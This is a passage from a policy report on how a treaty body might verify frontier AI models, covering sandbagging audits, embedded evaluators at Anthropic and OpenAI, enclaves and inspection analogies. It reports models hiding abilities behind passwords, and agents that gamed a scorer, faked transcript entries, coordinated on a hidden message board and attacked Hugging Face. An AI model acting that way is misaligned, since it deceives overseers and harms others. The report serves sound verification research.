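A model could score below a treaty's danger threshold by hiding its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether reviewers could catch this. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a kind of password. A second team had to work out which two.

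One of the cheating models, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on most of the tests. The other, Oak, failed only at hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation; its abilities returned when the indentation was two spaces.

The reviewers had the raw weights of all five models and 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes meant to detect deception from the models' activations. They classified only one model correctly, suspected all three honest models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

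The probes had pointed to Cedar, but the reviewers didn't trust them enough to rely on them. They had some reason for doubt, because the opposing team had trained one honest model to overuse double negatives, and this also set off the probes.

The reviewers then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models, and their score rose to two out of five. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test restored its full performance on that test, which revealed that it had been cheating. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the reviewers ran out of time to try it. An honest model also improved by 10 points on one test after this training, so an improvement did not prove cheating.

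A treaty body that only needs a realistic score might not have to identify which models are deliberately underperforming. It could train every model on a few correct answers before testing, which would bring out their abilities whether or not they had been hiding them. Taylor and colleagues caution that this may work less well on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own than on one with a planted password. The method also requires correct answers to train on, which are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research. It doesn't require custody, because AL2 already includes this kind of training and the developer's own machines can run it.

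### What only possession would allow

The main arguments for custody are that only a readable copy of the weights would guarantee that a treaty body could test a model without notice, test it after a deletion or withdrawal, and retest it with later methods. The body could also give its copy to a second laboratory to check a disputed finding, or compare two companies' weights directly even if both objected.

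None of the experiments on access tests how useful any of these powers is. Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights for future work. Taylor and colleagues gave reviewers the weights, but no other team examined the same models without them, and the reviewers had a fixed number of hours, as visitors would. More time would probably have let them catch Oak and clear one of the honest models, but either custody or a longer visit could have provided that time.

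A proper experiment on custody would give two equally skilled teams the same tools and hours, with one team working on the developer's machines and the other on its own copy of the weights. The developer could use whatever it saw of the tests to train its next model. Both teams would return a year later with better methods.

The developer would also have to be a real opponent. The team that built Cedar and Oak tried to win, but the rules barred it from training its models to defeat white-box detectors, and it delivered the models it was supposed to. Goyal, Sheshadri, Taylor and their colleagues all used open language models, so no company had a commercial secret at stake. Evidence of how much a company with a valuable secret will let reviewers see has to come from actual reviews.

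## Observed practice: review on the developer's premises

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers work inside their offices, and the companies and researchers published some of the terms. These reviews were voluntary and involved no international body, but they are still the best evidence of what a developer with valuable weights will show outsiders and how much it will let them publish.

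### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The following month Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company preferred giving evaluators access to publishing everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

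On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could accelerate other developers. METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

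METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A British parliamentary committee asked about the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

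Governments relying on a treaty body would be in the same position as that committee. They would receive a conclusion about a rival country's company without the evidence behind it, much as the elected members of the Security Council received a censored version of Iraq's weapons declaration in 2002. Custody would not help, because a body that held the weights would still have to keep the developer's secrets from its own member states.

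### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from the inside.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers in training, testing or internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
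| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then its monitoring | METR sets the priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

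Depending on the assessment, outside assessors may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

The restrictions are considerable, though. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the visiting staff, supplies their devices, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI approved or declined.

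The ban on publishing results about internal models would cripple a treaty that adopted it. Those models may be the most capable, and outsiders can test them only through this kind of review.

Apollo Research also may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions an essential part of the agreement. These explanations let readers discount a conclusion when important evidence is missing, but don't tell them what that evidence was.

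Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they were given much less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

In a separate three-week exercise, one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research had deep access to the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) could reach a conclusion about how well that system worked on a particular date.

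### Six days inside the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone, but many had impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat, and found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

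OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) details their findings and terms. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but had six in all, because the company invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

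The two sides had agreed on seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had asked to add.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only a specified weakness in each target |
| What happened, and when? | Agents set up the message board on 8 July, attacked Hugging Face from 11 July and mostly wound down on 12 July |
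| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes; at least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, apparently small trials of a way to fool the scorer |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes; about 1,200 agents used the message board |
| Did the exercises contribute? | Yes; an estimated 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into as instructed |

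The investigators reached these substantial findings from records, without querying the main model. A treaty body would not obtain such records by taking custody of weights.

The agreement also prevented the investigators from reaching some of the most important conclusions. They could not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own inquiry and planned repairs. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

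OpenAI published its own account of the whole incident on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this account ran to 37 pages, while the outside report, which covered part of the incident, ran to 91. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers helped validate its key findings. Outsiders therefore examined other parts of the incident too, but as advisers to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had not seen OpenAI's account before publication and could not vouch for it.

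The investigators were able to test the data they received. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. On their last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript in which each was written, and concluded that agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A company could defeat this test by editing the messages and transcripts to match, although that would be laborious with so many of both. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They relied on its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, and noticed no sign of redaction.

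Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, using roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they noticed no specific case. Inspectors who expected the host to cheat would need their own analysis model, and the host would have to let them bring it in.

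The investigators also had problems after they left the building. They had lost track of which agent wrote one passage they quoted, and while drafting off-site they could not confirm whether another agent had carried out an experiment it had agreed to. These problems are a good reason to let reviewers return to evidence kept under seal, but a weaker reason to take the model away.

The best argument for custody in this affair is that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. A treaty body with a readable copy could have tested whether the model would do worse things in other circumstances. But this was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a body that collected only released models would not have had it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly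 objects that testing only finished models could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed the public report to include thirty quotations from agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Even so, Wijk and colleagues reported that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. This was a much better outcome than METR had at Anthropic. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a company can describe how its agents misbehaved without revealing how it makes its research faster. Redaction would be a bigger obstacle for inspectors enforcing a limit on the pace of AI research, because their findings would concern how companies speed up that research.

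The investigators also knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. They acknowledged that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which the paper described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. At AAL-3 auditors assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out that the company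 has deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The necessary methods need more research before they are workable and affordable, and companies and auditors need to pilot them. The number of competent auditors also has to grow quickly without a loss of quality.

The Hugging Face investigation shows the technical difficulty. To rule out deception, the investigators would have needed proof that OpenAI had given them all the relevant records and had altered none. They could get that proof only from records OpenAI couldn't change, such as commitments made while the agents were running. The 2026 reviews probably come closest to AAL-2 in depth of access, but they were too narrow to cover a whole company.

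A treaty between rivals would need something near AAL-4, since each government would assume the other might lie. Custody does not reach that level either, because the body could be holding the wrong model.

### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives international inspectors a legal right to enter sites even when the owners object. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but rules known as managed access let it limit what the inspectors see.

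The convention's Verification Annex lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the thing has nothing to do with a violation.

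Most of these measures would suit AI developers quite well. A company could hide its training code while reviewers tested a model, or release only whether the model had passed. Random selection could help with the substitution problem. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 machines serving customers, and 5% of them run an undeclared model. If inspectors choose 50 machines at random and can reliably check the model on each, the chance that they find at least one violation is about

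1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

If only 1% of the machines run the undeclared model, the chance falls to about 39%, so inspectors would need a larger sample. They would have to choose the machines themselves and check them before the company could switch models.

The convention's timetable would be much too slow for that. A state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its point of entry, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Meanwhile, inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, a check that would catch barrels of chemicals but not weights sent over a network.

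States may also leave a legal right to inspect unused. No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, despite repeated accusations that some states have broken the convention. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Frontier models would be obvious candidates for the same exception.

### The centre that read Huawei's code

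In 2010 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance examined the source code (the human-readable form of a program) of its network equipment. Huawei owned and funded the centre, so the arrangement was closer to on-site review than to custody. From 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published annual reports, and outside auditors checked that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

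The reviewers found serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering, according to the oversight board's 2019 report. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library. British officials did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects.

But the centre struggled to show that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Networks run a compiled program, which a computer produces from the source code. Huawei's process for producing it was so disorderly that the reviewers could not reliably reproduce the same program from the source code. In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security.

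Reviewers of AI models could have the same trouble. Developers often compress weights before using them to serve customers, which changes the hash. The reviewers would need to repeat the compression and check that the result matches the file on the serving machines.

In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered network operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, making the security of its future products harder to judge. Reviewers had made detailed technical findings during a decade of access to the company's code, but they could not certify the safety of products whose components Huawei might soon have to change.

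### Would a right of entry make site visits work?

The main objection to on-site review is that the host controls the visit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced its terms in October, but those terms don't give METR a legal power to stay.

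One reply is to make access compulsory. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, required by law if companies would not offer it. A treaty could create such rights internationally, as some proposed American legislation would for government evaluators in the United States.

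Compulsory access would remove some of the host's advantages. Inspectors could choose their own questions and dates, interview staff without needing the company to confirm their answers, and treat a refusal as a violation. They would have less reason to soften a report in order to be invited back. The treaty could also attach consequences to their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on decisions.

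A legal right could still give inspectors less time than a cooperative company does. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts at most 84 hours unless the parties agree to extend it. The Hugging Face investigators had six days, and they needed the second and third visits because the first set of data was incomplete. An AI treaty would have to include a right to return and a duty to preserve models and records between visits.

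Releasing the findings would remain contentious even if the company lost its power to redact them, because its home government would probably demand a similar power. One compromise would be to let a few inspectors from different countries see all the evidence and require them to agree on a report that left out the secrets. The replacement sheets for the Tinner designs were a small version of this, but the Swiss court still wanted the originals, and a government accused of breaking an AI treaty might too.

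A right of entry also does not solve the substitution problem, because it does not make the host's computers trustworthy. Chemical weapons inspectors bring their own instruments, which they can check before and after a visit. Inspectors of AI models would need equipment they had supplied or examined, and the developer would need to know that it could not be used to take its weights off the premises.

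## Pilot tests: remote secure enclaves and jointly guarded computers

Reviewers who test a secret model have to run it on someone's computer. The developer could rig its machine to fake the results, and the reviewers could build theirs to copy the weights. A secure enclave is meant to solve this by having the chip protect both sides' secrets. A jointly guarded cluster relies more on walls, searches and guards. Enclaves have protected real secrets in a small pilot, but no rival states are known to have built a jointly guarded cluster.

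### How an enclave keeps two sets of secrets

If someone else runs the computer, they might read the data on it, or run a different program and send back false results. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an enclave guards against both:

1. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip during production. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
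2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. The computer's operator should see only scrambled data.
3. As the software loads, each layer takes a hash of the next before starting it, from the firmware up to the testing program.
4. The chip signs a report containing those hashes. The report must also include a random number that the person checking it has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
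5. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with the ones they expect. Only if they match does the developer send the weights and the evaluator send the test questions, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it, and shuts down. The temporary key disappears, so anything left in memory is unreadable.

A hash is not much use unless the parties know which software it belongs to. Ideally the software is public and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash. A single honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. But chip makers keep the lowest layers secret, so both parties have to trust those layers.

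The developer may also want to hide some of its code, since the program that runs a model can reveal the model's design. Trask and colleagues would let either side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Even when everything works, attestation can certify that the correct model processed the correct input, but not that the model made a good decision (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). A treaty body could likewise use the signed report to establish that an agreed test produced a certain score, but it would still have to work out what the score meant.

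### The first pilot, in 2024

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. Neither side risked real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. Each side also supplied a fake version of its material so a researcher could write the test without seeing the original.

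According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The machines needed 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

On 27 August 2026 Google announced a pilot with a proprietary model and secret questions, in a post by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Trask and colleagues describe the pilot in detail in *Double Blind Evals*. Six organisations or parts of organisations took part.

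| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Google Cloud | Ran the computer |
| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft, the software for submitting and approving code |
| MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium | Supplied questions from its AILuminate safety benchmark |
| AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing | Ran the AILuminate test and judged the answers |
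| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran a separate test with its own questions |

The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, alongside an Intel processor with its own enclave protection. The AILuminate questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute's questions were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The paper reports no scores.

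AVERI's staff read the answers themselves, so the enclave released the full text and not just a pass or fail. Releasing a secret model's full answers would be riskier, but the risk to Google was small because the public could already use this model.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure themselves. They found that the main bottleneck, as in 2024, was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. A treaty could settle the legal terms once for everyone, but code review would remain slow because each new model may need new software and a rival state would read every line with suspicion.

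The paper acknowledges several limitations of the pilot. Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary parts that would have taken too long to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The system has also not yet run across several machines, which the largest models would need.

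Google therefore owned the model, ran the computer and vouched for it. The weights never left Google's cloud, so the enclave had to protect them only from the evaluators. It also had to protect the evaluators' questions from Google. No developer is known to have tried the harder test of sending an unreleased model into a building controlled by an adversary.

The procedure also does not solve the substitution problem, because no step shows that the weights in the enclave belong to the model Google's customers use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements suggests requiring proof that the code and weights in the test match those used in training or deployment, but that proof depends on equipment outside the test enclave.

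Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. A developer hosting the enclave could end a test it expected to fail, but it would have to guess because it could not see the answers. A treaty could count an unexplained shutdown as a refusal to cooperate.

### Larger models and deeper access

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs at least 13 of them just to hold the weights. The test closest to that size ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight of Nvidia's larger H200 chips. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran it on a platform from Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, as McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* on Tinfoil's website.

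Pour Demain's evaluators used a tool that copies a model's activations as it runs, so this was a trial of white-box testing without a copy of the weights. The enclave made the work 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use, but the tool itself slowed it far more. In one comparison, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool would reduce the slowdown.

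Measurements on newer chips differ. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that properly configured enclaves on Nvidia's B200 chips reduced output by a low single-digit percentage. Phala, a company that sells enclave services, measured losses of 13–25% on the B300. The difference matters very little to a treaty body, though it matters a lot to a company serving millions of customers. With a 25% loss, a test that would take 100 hours on an ordinary machine would take about 133 hours, which inspectors could easily tolerate.

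### What attackers have broken

Several published attacks would let the company running a computer break an enclave's guarantees without help from the company that made the chip. This contradicts the claim by Trask and colleagues that the two companies would have to collude.

The most serious attack for a treaty is probably *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which researchers disclosed in 2025. They broke the enclaves on recent Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack. They extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then produce valid reports for software running without protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. An attacker could use such a forged report to trick a developer into sending its weights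 to an unprotected machine, or a treaty body into accepting a score from a test that never ran.

TEE.fail is one of several such attacks. Another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, defeated Intel and AMD enclaves that used an older type of memory. Its device cost $50, according to a headline in The Hacker News (2025). In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another low-cost device, which can interfere with protected programs on Intel and AMD machines and forge attestation reports on Intel machines.

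These attacks require access to the hardware, but others do not. In April 2026, AMD issued a patch for a flaw called Fabricked that let a malicious host read an enclave's memory and forge its reports. Researchers had told the company about it the previous August, according to Tom's Hardware. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two more attacks on AMD enclaves that followed in November, one of which also allows forged reports. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a different weakness in how users connect to enclaves. A user can check a genuine machine and still send data to a compromised one. None of the seven fixes they tested prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

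An enclave's startup check also doesn't cover everything that happens later. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a dangerous model tampered with its surroundings during a test, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, points out that software can add to an enclave's memory after it starts without the additions appearing in the attestation report. Detecting such a change would require further safeguards.

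ANSSI concluded that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks. It recommends them as an extra layer of defence, but advises anyone facing such an administrator to use a provider they trust or their own hardware in a guarded place. A developer sending weights to a rival's data centre would face this threat.

Intel and AMD reply that they did not design their enclaves to resist physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider, but governments checking each other's AI models would have to assume that the host wants to break in. Intel has indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption on its current processors to stop attacks like TEE.fail, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a real fix requires new hardware. Until then, the practical defence is to keep attackers away from the machine. An attacker's potential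 gain depends on who controls the building.

| Who controls the building | What breaking the enclave could give them |
|---|---|
| The developer | The secret tests, and the power to forge a score |
| The treaty body | A readable copy of the weights |
| A cloud company | Any of these, for itself or its home government |

An enclave in the treaty body's own building is therefore closer to custody than it looks, because the body's staff might be able to read the encrypted copy of the weights with $1,000 worth of second-hand equipment.

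### Whose chips and whose keys

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely entirely on chip makers based in one country. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can, in principle, produce a valid report about any software without having the chip. China would have to believe that Washington had never obtained the means to do this, and no inspection of a data centre could settle that.

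An American developer might be willing to send its weights to an enclave on an American chip, since it already depends on the same manufacturers. A Chinese inspector would have much more reason to doubt the resulting score. A Chinese developer that sent its weights there would have to worry about a hidden way to read them. A treaty body with members from both countries would have to deal with all these suspicions.

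Inspecting the chips would help, but it is hard. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security study of Nvidia's system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD enclaves and related hardware. They also note that companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their chips, and that hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture.

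Gloria Z is nevertheless fairly optimistic. Companies already sell private AI services that run in enclaves, so they have a commercial reason to fix the flaws, and several projects are developing security chips with published designs. Gloria Z thinks the hardest problem is still who creates and certifies the keys.

Cost may be less of an obstacle for testing than for monitoring. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is a strong objection to any scheme that needs trustworthy chips in every data centre. A treaty body that only wanted to test models could manage with a few dozen chips, so it could afford to have both sides examine each one and to discard them afterwards.

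### A cluster that both sides guard

In a jointly guarded cluster, the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers. It can be confident in the results because the developer has no chance to rig the machines. The developer controls everything around the computers. Its guards search people on the way out to stop them from taking storage devices, and its engineers limit what travels over any cable. The developer may also have to enclose the room in a metal cage to block radio signals.

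Suppose a treaty body brings two servers with eight H100s each to such a room. The developer loads the weights. The body's staff run their tests while the developer's staff watch, and write down the results. The developer checks that the results contain only what the parties agreed to release, and the body's staff then leave with them. Neither side has to trust a chip to protect its secrets from people who have physical access to the chip, although the body still has to trust the chips to compute correctly.

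Baker and colleagues admit that someone could get round these measures, for instance by bribing a guard, but point out that a developer already runs this risk in its own data centres. Knowing the tests in advance also lets the developer subtract the expected results from whatever the verifier wants to take out and look for anything extra.

This last safeguard gives up the secrecy of the tests, which an enclave protects better. One compromise is to run an enclave inside the guarded room. A thief would then have to defeat both the chip and the guards, but the developer would know less about what it was letting out.

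In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed clusters of this kind among the things to be built. The parts are ordinary: servers, locked doors, cameras and searches. But the field lacks experience of two parties who really distrust each other agreeing on details, such as who may repair a broken machine or whether a technician may bring in a laptop. A trial between two competing companies would be a cheap way to start.

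### The warhead inspectors' version

Nuclear laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector could confirm that a sealed container held a warhead by measuring its radiation in detail, but the measurement would also reveal design secrets. An information barrier takes the measurement inside a closed device, compares it with agreed criteria and shows the inspector only a red or green light.

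Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system in the Trilateral Initiative. It would have checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was the type used in weapons, and whether it exceeded a minimum amount. The states never put the system into regular use. From 2007, Britain and Norway built an information barrier together and practised inspections with radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon. No treaty has yet used one to inspect warheads.

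The host of a warhead inspection has to be sure that the measuring device leaks nothing, and the inspector that nobody has rigged it to give a false pass. One solution is for both sides to agree on a design and build several copies. The inspectors then pick one at random for the measurement and take another home to dismantle. They can't take home the one that measured the warhead, because its memory might contain secrets.

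Specialists in information barriers prefer simple electronics because both sides have to understand every part. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser demonstrated a detector built around a processor from 1975, partly because nobody designing a chip then could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. That processor has about 3,500 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion, too many for inspectors to check one by one. This is the best reason for a jointly guarded cluster to rely on controlling the room instead of proving that the machine is harmless.

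Another difference is that a faulty cluster could leak the entire model, ready to run, whereas a faulty barrier might leak a radiation measurement that an expert could use to work out something about a bomb. But weights are much easier to identify than warheads. A hash establishes that a file is the one the developer committed to earlier, while a warhead inspector has to infer what is in the container from a few physical properties or compare it with another warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

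A red or green light also can't convey much of what an AI inspector would want to learn. It could show whether a model scored above 60 on an agreed test, but an inspector looking for a hidden objective would have to read the model's answers and follow up on the odd ones. An AI treaty would therefore need a barrier that lets more information through while protecting a more valuable secret.

### Does loading the weights count as custody?

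In a jointly guarded cluster, the treaty body owns the computers and the developer controls what leaves it, so neither fully controls where the weights are stored. Whether this amounts to custody depends on whether the body could remove a readable copy without the developer's help.

If the cluster is on the developer's premises, the body could not do that unless it smuggled something past the guards. This arrangement is on-site review with the inspectors' own computers, and it deals with the main weakness of ordinary visits, which is that the host supplies the machine. If the cluster is in the treaty body's headquarters, the developer's guards have only as much authority as the host country allows. Police could order them out of the building while the weights were still in memory. The body therefore effectively has custody for as long as the test lasts, and a developer would be right to treat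 the arrangement that way.

Holding a model for less time also reduces the risk of losing it. Suppose a permanent vault has a 5% chance of losing a model in a year. If the risk were proportional to time, an equally secure cluster that held the model for two weeks would have about a 0.2% chance of losing it. The real figure would probably be higher, because a spy who knew the test date could prepare for it, and the arrival of new equipment and visitors creates opportunities that a sealed vault does not.

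Temporary possession also becomes permanent if the body keeps a drive that still holds the weights. Deleting a file does not reliably erase it, and the developer can't be certain that the verifier's machine has no hidden storage. As with the warhead detectors, the safest rule is that inspectors never take away equipment that has handled the weights. The developer can't keep the machines either, because they may also contain the secret tests. The two sides would have to jointly destroy the parts that store data. Even scrapping all 16 chips from the two servers would cost only about $480,000 at $30,000 each, which is little compared with the value of a frontier model.

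With these rules, a jointly guarded cluster on the developer's site could give inspectors most of the technical freedom that custody offers. They could examine activations, retrain the model and spend weeks following an unexpected result. But they would have to return for any later test, which would be possible only if the developer let them in and still had the weights.

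## Technical tests of attestation without access to the weights

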